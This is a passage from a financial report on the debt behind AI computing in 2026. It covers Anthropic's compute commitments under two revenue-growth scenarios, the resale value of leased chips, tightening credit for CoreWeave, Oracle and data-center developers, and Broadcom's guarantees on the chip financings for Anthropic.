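Anthropic can get out of some of this. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was in contracts with termination rights or with conditions that must be met before they begin, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) notes that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's firm commitment to SpaceX is therefore less than $4 billion at any time.

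The big cloud contracts are much harder to cancel. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor site's tally of computing contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. These rights don't help Anthropic if the computers arrive on time but it has lost its customers.

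In June, Anthropic's customers had only about $10.8 billion of contracted spending left, less than one quarter's revenue. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of the company's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

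So far, customers have chosen to buy more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million a year, so Anthropic, unlike Nscale, does not depend on one or two buyers.

### Two growth rates

Whether Anthropic can pay depends on how fast it grows. The table compares its commitments with its revenue if sales grow steadily by 25% or 100% a year from the third quarter's level. It spreads the $381 billion evenly, although the real payments probably start lower and rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

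| Twelve months to September | Commitments ($bn) | Revenue at 25% growth ($bn) | Revenue at 100% growth ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71 | 78 | 107 |
| 2028 | 117 | 98 | 213 |
| 2029 | 117 | 122 | 426 |
| 2030 | 117 | 153 | 853 |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Its other costs, excluding the donation charge, were about a third of revenue. If they stay at a third, doubling revenue would leave just enough to cover the commitments in the first year and plenty to spare after that. Four doublings in a row seem unlikely, but Anthropic needs only the first two to meet its commitments.

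At 25% growth, Anthropic would fall short every year, by about $120 billion in total by September 2030. That would be painful, but Anthropic could cover it. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On these assumptions, the lenders to the June chip project would get their rent through at least 2030 even if growth slowed abruptly.

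The assumptions leave out several things. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that are not in the total because they have no fixed price. The assumptions also hold only if Anthropic stops signing new deals, which is difficult while its competitors keep buying. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so some of that money could disappear when Anthropic most needed it.

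Anthropic has committed to spending $71 billion on computing over the next 12 months, which is modest by its recent standards. You found that its computing bill had been growing fourfold each year, and at that rate it would spend about $100 billion over the same period. Anthropic was short of computing in 2026 because it had committed to too little in earlier years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a company that books too little computing loses customers to competitors, while one that books too much may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. Taken literally, that leaves up to a 10% chance of serious trouble. Buyers of the unguaranteed B notes could accept that risk, because the notes' extra interest covers a default risk of about 4% a year,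 or 18% over five years. But Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed the SpaceX deal or the June chip lease.

### Whether money will limit the growth of computing

In August, Epoch AI used the loans for Anthropic's chips and the five Fluidstack sites to test whether a lack of money would stop AI companies from adding computing power. It traced the loans through public disclosures, then worked out who would pay each lender if Anthropic or Fluidstack stopped paying. Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI could support far larger deals because their revenue had grown quickly. It concluded that financing was "unlikely to be the immediate limit" on the growth of computing.

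Events in the autumn support that conclusion for Anthropic, which had no trouble selling shares. But the experience of the fastest-growing lab can't show how many other companies failed to get a loan. In May, The Information introduced a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda by calling capital the "primary bottleneck". That may be true for neoclouds, which often borrow on their own weak credit, whereas Anthropic's project could use Broadcom's.

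The sums have also changed. Anthropic's commitments in November were 18 times the debt that Epoch AI had traced, and suppliers will have to borrow for much of the equipment. Above all, the study examined whether investors would lend, not whether they would be repaid. If credit is easy to get, companies can build more than their customers will eventually pay for.

### How many deals depend on two customers

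AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI accounted for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, together 89% of the total. Microsoft was the third-largest buyer, with $70.9 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the big cloud companies' orders on this list. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion comes from OpenAI. Microsoft has about the same amount, including $250 billion from OpenAI and at least $45 billion from Anthropic. The two labs account for all of Amazon's $248 billion. These shares overstate the labs' importance to the cloud companies' total business, because the list includes only AI computing deals, not ordinary cloud customers. It also counts some contracts at the most the buyer might spend.

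Smaller suppliers are extremely dependent on the labs' commitments. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the labs' largest commitments with their suppliers' sales and found that those at Nscale equaled 3,133 times a year's revenue. A bank that lends to Nscale is lending against Anthropic's and Microsoft's promises, because it can learn almost nothing from the company's past results.

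On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, when investors had been expecting about $70 billion. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%. The declines suggested how quickly trouble could spread, though other news may have contributed and falling share prices are much less serious than missed loan payments. Most of the revenue gap came from a difference in definitions. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI does not, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to compare the two.

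Lenders know even less about OpenAI than about Anthropic. OpenAI had made no public filing of its own by mid-November, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed.

Having two large customers gives suppliers some protection. If businesses switched from Claude to ChatGPT, OpenAI would need more computing as Anthropic needed less, and might take over some of Anthropic's capacity. A price war or a general loss of interest in AI would hurt both labs at once. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, while higher usage added about $6 billion.

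Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. That demand makes it easier to find new renters for ordinary Nvidia chips, but it helps less with a gigawatt campus, because few other customers could use one.

### What the chips would be worth to someone else

If Anthropic stopped paying, the value of the June lenders' collateral would depend on what another company would pay to rent used TPUs. Immediately available computing was expensive in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. An owner with chips to rent that quarter could probably have found a customer easily.

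Older chips have a less encouraging record. Quinn Emanuel estimates that H100 rents fell by 70–90% between 2023 and March 2026, which works out at roughly a third to a half each year. Rents started unusually high because chips were very scarce in 2023, and part of the fall came from the end of that shortage. But the June deal was also made during a shortage, so rents could fall again when this one ends.

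The table applies different rates of decline to the June deal. In each scenario, Anthropic defaults after two years, when the SPV still owes $21.9 billion, and a new tenant takes the racks for the remaining three years at the market rent.

| Fall in market rent each year | New rent ($bn a year) | Debt it can repay at 6% ($bn) | Shortfall ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 21.9 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
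| One third | 3.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| One half | 2.0 | 5.5 | 16.4 |

If TPU rents fell as fast as H100 rents did, the new rent would repay less than half of the debt. Broadcom backs the senior notes, so it would have to cover most of the shortfall. The holders of the B notes would probably lose everything.

A chip usually becomes uneconomic before it breaks, so its useful life depends on whether chips or electricity are scarce. A shortage of chips keeps older ones in use. When electricity is short, an owner with a fixed power connection may earn more by replacing working chips with new ones that do more computing with the same electricity.

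New supply will matter at least as much. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. After three more years at that rate, manufacturers would be selling about 16 times as much computing power each quarter as they do now. A rack delivered in 2026 would have to compete with all the chips sold in the meantime. Demand has kept up so far, and if that continues, old chips could still earn a decent rent. If demand only doubled each year, supply would soon overtake it.

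TPUs are harder to value than Nvidia chips because they have no comparable rental history. For years Google kept them in its own data centers and sold time on them through its cloud service. Nvidia's chips have many owners, so a lender can look up what an H100 rents for.

A company with enough engineers can move its software from Nvidia's chips to TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A large lab desperate for computing might accept the extra work, while a smaller company would want a lower rent in return. The discount would probably be largest in a slump, when Nvidia chips would also be cheap and Anthropic would be most likely to default.

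### A shortage of computing and missing productivity gains

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in mid-November. Companies were paying extra for computing they could use immediately, which is better evidence of demand than a forecast or a signed contract. Moody's had worried in 2025 that future computing needs were uncertain, but through the end of 2026 those needs were higher than most companies had planned for.

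But much of this demand comes from labs that are building their next models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, while serving its customers cost $2.4 billion. About four-fifths of the total was therefore spent in the hope of future sales. Research spending will continue as long as revenue grows or investors are willing to fund it. If revenue growth and investor funding both stopped, demand for computing could fall much faster than customers' use of Claude.

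Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth more to them than it costs, and Slok found little sign of that in the autumn. In October, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* reported "zero financial payoff" for US companies outside the tech sector. Another Apollo note, *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*, looked at total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. These notes deserve some weight because they go against Apollo's interest as a seller of AI debt.

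They do not conflict with Slok's estimate in November that AI investment had added 1.3 percentage points to US growth. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody uses it, whereas productivity rises only when companies get more done with the same resources. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published online by *Fortune* in October, gave a rather bleak picture by pairing Slok's finding with Goldman Sachs' view that the boost from building had nearly peaked.

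The productivity result is weaker evidence than it seems. You and Bye put the two labs' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, which is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of their customers are abroad. If the labs' customers got $2 of value for every $1 they paid, their net gain would also be about 0.3% of GDP, too small to distinguish from the ordinary errors in productivity statistics.

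The missing profits are harder to dismiss, because a company should notice whether its own costs have fallen. Competition may have forced companies to pass the savings on to their customers, and many companies were probably still paying to experiment. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that they expect a benefit, but they can undo the increase within weeks if they don't see one.

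Slok himself remained fairly hopeful. Kotlikoff (2026) found him more optimistic than his host in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, a late-November podcast. AI is on course to make up more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030, according to figures in the episode.

Lenders depend on when AI's productivity gains arrive. Slok and colleagues' October charts show that analysts' forecast of hyperscaler capital spending in 2027 had risen from $495 billion to $1.13 trillion in a year. Most of what that money buys will be running before 2030, and Anthropic's largest commitments fall due in the same years. Productivity gains that arrived in the mid-2030s could come too late to repay a five-year loan on chips, even if they proved the technology's value.

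## Lenders' terms for AI debt, July to December 2026

Companies around the world sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. The largest cloud companies could still borrow cheaply that autumn, but lenders had begun to examine much more closely who would repay each loan. In late November one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 18%, though the company had sold similar bonds at less than 10% in June.

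### Easy money in early summer

Hyperscalers issued around $152 billion of bonds in the first four and a half months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to IESE Insight (2026). Demand was already strong in October 2025, when investors placed $125 billion of orders for $30 billion of Meta bonds.

Weaker borrowers benefited too. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data center that CoreWeave will use. Similar debt had cost 10% in November, according to Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds, which no specific asset or contract backs, yielded 9.675% when it sold them that month.

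*Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious* (Alvarez, 2026) summarizes what investors told S&P staff at conferences and in private meetings. Investors agreed that demand was strong, but they already had doubts. They asked who would bear the loss if a complicated deal failed, whether a building designed for one tenant would suit another, and whether the legal protections in loan contracts were keeping up with the deals. In June these doubts had little effect on what borrowers paid.

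### Oracle's downgrade and S&P's August forecast

*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that by mid-July demand for hyperscalers' bonds was falling sharply while the companies were selling more of them. At the end of the month, Fortune (2026) cited an S&P Global count showing that hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia had sold $225 billion in bonds so far that year.

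S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9. The new rating had a stable outlook, according to 界面新闻's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026). S&P admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that S&P expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than it took in during fiscal 2027, nearly double S&P's earlier forecast. If Oracle borrowed all of that, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $420 million a year.

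Like Moody's in 2025, S&P was concerned about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, which accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue.

Bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk than S&P rated it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. In September, Koharki (2026) argued that even BBB- was too generous, in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

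The rating agencies did not downgrade the whole sector. S&P still rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA after Oracle's downgrade. Moody's still rated Oracle one step higher than S&P did. In June, all three large agencies had rated SpaceX investment grade. Bond prices changed much more than ratings over the following months.

S&P Global Ratings did not change any ratings in its August 27 report, which forecast more than $1.3 trillion of capital expenditure by 2027. But it did not expect the six hyperscalers' negative cash flow to recover until 2029. In an earlier report, covered in FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), S&P had expected cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, and had warned that the companies' ratings could suffer if it did not improve.

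S&P generally assumes in its models that from 2028 AI revenue will grow faster and capital expenditure will grow more slowly. A five-year bond sold in 2026 falls due in 2031, so if that shift came two years late, a company might have to repay the bond with new borrowing. Microsoft could probably do that easily, but a company rated one step above junk might pay much more to borrow.

### Fewer bond sales in September

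The drop in AI-related debt sales from June to September exaggerates the slowdown, because June was the busiest month of the year. Companies had sold $466 billion of this debt in 2026 by the end of September, or about $52 billion a month. September's total was 80% below June's and more than 50% below that monthly average.

Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and gave three reasons. Hyperscalers had already raised much of the money they needed, with six of them selling about $254 billion of bonds by then. New data centers were having trouble with permits, power supply and local politics. Interest rates had risen so quickly that some developers might have to renegotiate their deals. Only the first reason is harmless to lenders. Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging such deals, so it has some reason to be optimistic.

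No company sold AI-related investment-grade bonds in the US in September. Amazon instead raised £4.25 billion in sterling, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that backs OpenAI, sold about $10 billion of junk bonds. SoftBank accounted for more than 40% of the month's total.

Estimates for the year depend heavily on what counts as AI debt. Goldman Sachs (2026) had counted nearly $500 billion by August. Morgan Stanley expected nearly $570 billion for the full year, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* (2026). If that forecast used the same definition as its September count, companies had about $104 billion of debt left to sell, or $35 billion a month. *The Economist* counted nearly $850 billion by mid-October because it included the whole supply chain, even electric utilities.

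The *Wall Street Journal* reported that AI-linked companies had issued 49% of the year's new investment-grade bonds, which is probably the largest estimate, and IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026) repeated it. US companies of all kinds had issued $1.9 trillion of debt by the end of August, and Morgan Stanley's worldwide total for AI debt a month later was only about a quarter of that. The 49% figure must therefore be based on a very broad definition of AI-linked debt.

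Bond prices suggest that lenders had become more demanding. In late September, AI-related investment-grade bonds paid about 1.15 percentage points more than government bonds, compared with 0.78 for the investment-grade market overall, according to *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. A manager at BlackRock said some companies rated double-A were paying almost as much as triple-B companies.

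Investors still had money to lend. Aon, an insurance broker, received $65 billion of orders when it sold $13.5 billion of bonds that month, whereas Alphabet had needed to offer a large discount to complete its sale in August. Portfolio managers told Reuters they were worried about how many more bonds hyperscalers would issue, though they did not expect them to default. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026.

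The hyperscalers can easily afford the extra cost. The gap of 0.37 percentage points comes to $3.7 million a year on $1 billion of debt, or about $1.6 billion a year on the full $420 billion.

### The warnings from Apollo and Ares

On September 16 Slok warned that hyperscaler debt was becoming riskier. Credit default swaps on these companies were getting more expensive, which he blamed on "rising leverage, negative free cash flow and uncertain payback on depreciating assets" in a note that Mark (2026) relayed in *Hyperscaler debt signals warning sign, Apollo cautions*. Banks that help to sell new bonds can also push up swap prices by buying swaps to protect themselves, even if nobody thinks the borrower has become weaker. Slok argued that this was not the cause, because swaps on the banks themselves would have risen too, and they had not.

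Wallstreetcn reported that the gap between swaps on hyperscalers and swaps on banks had widened from zero to 60 basis points. This suggests the problem was specific to hyperscalers, but it doesn't show that investors thought they had become less able to repay. Investors who already owned as much Meta or Oracle debt as they wanted might buy swaps to reduce their exposure, which would have the same effect on prices. BlackRock's manager thought supply and demand explained the wider spreads. Apollo also sells private debt, which looks more attractive when public bonds look risky.

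Ares, another large private lender, raised a different problem in its fall newsletter. It had found well over 100 digital infrastructure financings in the previous 12 months, and although their issuers, structures and rating agencies differed, the risk in all of them led back to eight companies. Six were Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were involved indirectly, as the customers behind many of the deals.

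Investors asked for more interest without expecting defaults partly because many funds limit how much they can lend to any one company. Suppose a fund can put up to 3% of its money into Meta. If it has 2% in Meta's bonds and 0.9% in the bonds of the company that owns Hyperion, and counts both as Meta debt, it can lend only another 0.1%. A manager at Wellington told Reuters that some institutional investors were reaching their limits in this way.

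### Discounts on junk bonds

Developers with junk ratings were also paying more. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds in September at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $35 million less than it has to repay. It owes 7.875% interest and agreed to repay some of the principal in installments. The Information reported these terms, which 董 relayed in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*.

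All four junk-rated data-center bonds issued since July were sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Having Meta as the eventual user no longer satisfied CleanSpark's investors, who also wanted to be paid for the risk that the building would be late or badly built.

Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ had also become more cautious about data-center loans. All three had helped lead loans for Oracle's sites. Oracle's force majeure notice over the late power supply in New Mexico had just given lenders a reason to review their contracts. But no developer had yet withdrawn a major deal. A bond manager at Manulife said many companies were racing to open as much capacity as possible and cared less about the interest rate.

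### CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank in October

On October 14 the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% and the company's shares fell about 15.5%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, had trouble finding a single cause for these moves. US inflation had come in higher than expected that morning, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds briefly rose above 5.3%.

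Higher Treasury yields raise borrowing costs for everyone, but they can explain only part of CoreWeave's problem. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% that day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was an 18-month high, but little more than half the yield on CoreWeave's bonds.

Swap prices for several AI companies reached records at the same time. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, another Reuters story, gives the prices behind this table:

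| Company | Yearly cost of insuring $1 billion of its bonds for five years |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $28.8 million |
| SoftBank | $42.4 million |
| CoreWeave | More than $100 million |

In April, the most expensive swap on any hyperscaler cost $16 million a year on the same amount. If Treasuries yielded 5% and bonds were priced in line with the swaps, Oracle would pay about 7.9% to borrow and SoftBank about 9.2%.

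According to *The Economist*, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026), the swaps implied a better than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. That figure depends on how much lenders are assumed to lose in a default. The swaps cost about 11% a year at their mid-October peak. If lenders would lose 60% of their money, the sellers break even at a default risk of about 18% a year, or 64% over five years. If lenders would lose 80%, the break-even risk is about 14% a year, or 52% over five years.

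CoreWeave's unsecured lenders might well lose 80% in a default, because other lenders have first claim on many of its chips and contracts. Sellers of swaps also want a profit for taking the risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than either estimate. Even so, investors clearly thought default was a serious possibility.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told his staff that the market at times "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Second-quarter revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $2.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). But the company lost $626 million in that quarter and spent $640 million on interest, about a quarter of its revenue.

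CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more, while its customers sign shorter contracts. If customers leave when their contracts end, it still owes the rent, which is another risk that growth doesn't remove. *The New York Times*, cited by Parekh, put CoreWeave's total liabilities at $72 billion, about twice the $35.6 billion of debt it had reported at the end of June.

### Why CoreWeave can borrow at 7% or 15%

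In late November, banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave at about 7% to 7.5% interest. The money would buy chips for Meta to use at a data center in Georgia. The banks had not yet started selling the loan, so its rate could still change. On November 25, the day Bloomberg reported the loan, an unsecured CoreWeave bond due in 2031 fell to a record low and yielded 18% (Ehsan, 2026, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*).

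| Date in 2026 | Debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| June | Applied Digital's bonds for a CoreWeave site | 7% |
| June | CoreWeave's new unsecured bonds | 9.675% |
| Mid-October | The same CoreWeave bonds | About 15% |
| November 25 | Planned CoreWeave loan for Meta's chips | 7–7.5% |
| November 25 | CoreWeave's unsecured bond due in 2031 | 18% |

Debt that depended on a signed contract cost about as much in November as in June, while the yield on debt that depended on CoreWeave as a whole nearly doubled. Compared with borrowing at 7%, a company would pay an extra $80 million a year in interest on every $1 billion at 15%, and an extra $110 million at 18%.

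The planned loan is cheaper because Meta's payments would cover it. Meta has not guaranteed the debt, but it is a strong customer with a contract to pay. The lenders could also take the chips if CoreWeave defaulted, and they would be repaid gradually rather than all at the end. Ehsan reports that the loan should earn an investment-grade rating even though CoreWeave is rated junk. Insurers that can't buy junk debt could then take part in the loan.

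The order of payment also matters. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, examined seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the money from each contract goes first to that contract's own lenders. CoreWeave can use only what is left to pay its unsecured bondholders. For example, a $1 billion loan at 7%, repaid in equal installments over five years, needs about $244 million a year:

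| Contract income after running costs ($m a year) | Paid to the contract's lenders ($m) | Left for CoreWeave ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 244 | 76 |
| 260 | 244 | 16 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

If income falls about 19%, from $320 million to $260 million, the contract's lenders are still paid in full, but the amount left for CoreWeave falls by 79%. Each new secured loan can therefore make the unsecured bonds riskier, unless the new contract brings in plenty of spare cash.

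The 15% and 18% yields are what a new buyer would earn by buying CoreWeave's existing bonds cheaply from another investor, not what CoreWeave pays on them. The average cost of all its debt was 7.9% at the end of the third quarter. A fall in its bond price costs the company nothing until it has to borrow more or replace old debt.

On November 10, CoreWeave said it did not plan to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. It expected loans against its contracts to cover 70% to 100% of the cost of the equipment those contracts required. If loans had covered only 70% of the $14.5 billion it spent on capital projects in the third quarter, CoreWeave would have needed $4.35 billion from elsewhere.

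Customers are supplying some of that money. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, enough to fill that gap for about two quarters. But customers that pay in advance will not be paying that money later, when CoreWeave has interest due. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, if the third quarter's pace continues, 43% to 62% of the principal CoreWeave must repay in 2027 falls outside the contract loans.

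Customer contracts do not always protect lenders for the whole life of a loan. In August, CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it last about three years on average, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At 9% interest with equal yearly payments, CoreWeave would still owe nearly $1.2 billion after three years. It would then need to find new customers for three-year-old chips or repay the balance from other income.

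Lenders also charged some neoclouds more than others. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* compared what the two companies paid above SOFR, a short-term benchmark rate. On $1 billion of debt, the difference of 3 percentage points would cost CoreWeave an extra $30 million a year.

### Falling share prices and the money needed for 2027

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5 to close about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It was slightly lower still on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). By late November, CoreWeave's shares had lost about 40% of their value in 2026 and were 77% below their record.

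A falling share price can make a loan riskier because a company in trouble may need to raise money by selling shares, though the fall itself is not a loss for the lender. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, had put its stock-market listing on hold by mid-October. It needed $174 billion to carry out its contracts and had not finished any data centers, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Parekh. Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needed for its planned sites. Anthropic had no such difficulty selling shares in November.

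Hyperscalers will need much more money in 2027. Morgan Stanley expected six of them to spend about $1.4 trillion, while most analysts expected $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The $420 billion in new debt that Goldman Sachs forecast would cover 30% of Morgan Stanley's figure. The companies would have to pay for the rest with cash from their businesses, new shares or borrowing by others. The $420 billion would pay for 10 to 20 gigawatts of data centers at $21 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt, the range of the Cleary Gottlieb and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates.

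Morgan Stanley thought higher interest rates would hardly affect the strongest hyperscalers' plans. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had more cash than debt, and borrowing was still cheaper for them than selling shares. Developers and neoclouds are much less able to absorb the higher financing costs that Apollo warned about in December.

### What regulators said about banks and insurers

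In November, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve published totals of more than $4 trillion and $3 trillion, respectively, for what the technology companies might owe. These totals do not show how much banks and insurers could lose.

Banks could probably absorb losses on their direct loans. By the Chicago Fed's average, these loans equal 0.8% of a bank's assets, or $800 million at a bank with $100 billion of assets. If every borrower defaulted and the bank recovered 60% of the money, it would lose $320 million, or about 0.3% of its assets. That would hurt its profits but probably wouldn't threaten its survival. A bank that specialized in data centers could lose far more, and this estimate excludes any losses through private-credit firms.

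Life insurers are harder to assess, because outsiders can't easily tell how much of their private credit depends on AI companies. If a rating agency cut a contract-backed loan to junk, an insurer might have to set aside more capital or sell the loan, even if the borrower had never missed a payment.

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in September that the volume of bonds from large technology companies was crowding out other borrowing and helping to push up Treasury yields. Older bonds lose value when yields rise, so this can hurt banks and insurers that have never lent to an AI company. Investment-grade bonds lost investors 3% in the first nine months of 2026, after counting interest. Bond funds are more exposed to such losses than insurers because they may have to sell if their customers withdraw money.

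### Expensive money without major defaults

The five hyperscalers, SoftBank and CoreWeave had not publicly defaulted on any of their debt by late November. An investor who sells a CoreWeave bond after it falls to 77 cents on the dollar takes a loss, but one who keeps it loses nothing if CoreWeave pays in full. Defaults on private loans are harder to count because a lender can give a struggling borrower more time or let it add unpaid interest to the debt, and the public may never hear about it.

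High interest rates can still lead to defaults later. Suppose a developer builds a $1 billion data center that earns $120 million a year, and borrows $800 million of the cost. At 7%, the annual interest is $56 million. At 11%, it is $88 million, which leaves $32 million to repay the loan and pay the owners. If construction problems cut annual earnings to $80 million, the project can pay its interest at 7% but not at 11%.

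Some people in the industry see the tighter terms as healthy. A banker quoted by The Information described a shift toward better credit ratings and projects. Earlier in the year, investors had backed inexperienced developers because those deals paid more interest, but by September they could get similar returns from safer bonds. Parekh expected the data centers to be built anyway, but more slowly and with more careful financing.

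The November loan supports this view. Mitsubishi UFJ had become more cautious about data-center loans by September, but it was now helping to arrange a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, with Meta as the customer. Investors had already shown enough interest to cover the full amount. They were still willing to lend to a company with distressed bonds when the project had a strong customer. If fewer weak projects get funded, fewer data centers should end up empty.

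But choosing safer deals also makes lenders more dependent on the same few customers. A bank that turns down an unknown developer and lends against another Meta contract makes a better loan but increases its exposure to one of Ares's eight names. If lenders everywhere do this, individual loans will fail less often, but a serious problem at one large company will hurt more lenders at once.

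## The second Anthropic chip financing and Broadcom's guarantees, July to December 2026

On October 26, 2026, three banks and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to buy Broadcom's chips for Anthropic, nearly twice the size of the June deal. As in June, the borrower is a new SPV, and Broadcom provides a guarantee to the senior lenders. But the deal almost failed, and its riskiest debt is about four times as large as in June and more expensive. Broadcom's maximum guarantees on the two deals now total more than $70 billion.

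### Reselling the June debt

Apollo and Blackstone had planned from the start to keep large parts of the June debt and sell the rest. Lenders resold some of it in July. In late October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apollo had not finished selling, while an Apollo spokesperson said the firm had sold all of the debt, according to 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行*.

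Both accounts could be accurate if Apollo counts notes that went to its own funds and to Athene, its insurance company. Apollo says Blackstone also lent partly through its credit and insurance business. A sale to an outside buyer is better evidence of demand than a transfer to a fund under the same management. The notes are private and do not trade on an exchange, so outsiders cannot follow their price as they can with CoreWeave's bonds.

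By October many banks still held AI loans they had meant to sell, which made new deals harder. Some had sold loans at a discount to make room.

### How a $100 billion plan became a $63 billion deal

Bloomberg reported the financing talks on August 20. According to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026), Broadcom wanted more than $60 billion, and possibly $100 billion, to finance chips for Anthropic and other companies. The plan had about $30 billion of junior debt and $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom would guarantee part of the senior debt. By early October the target was $60 billion, according to *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (The American Bazaar, 2026).

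Some of the banks then considered leaving the deal. Interest rates had risen, AI lending looked riskier, and they thought it paid too little. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the weekend before the announcement negotiating with bank executives. He agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses, and the banks stayed.

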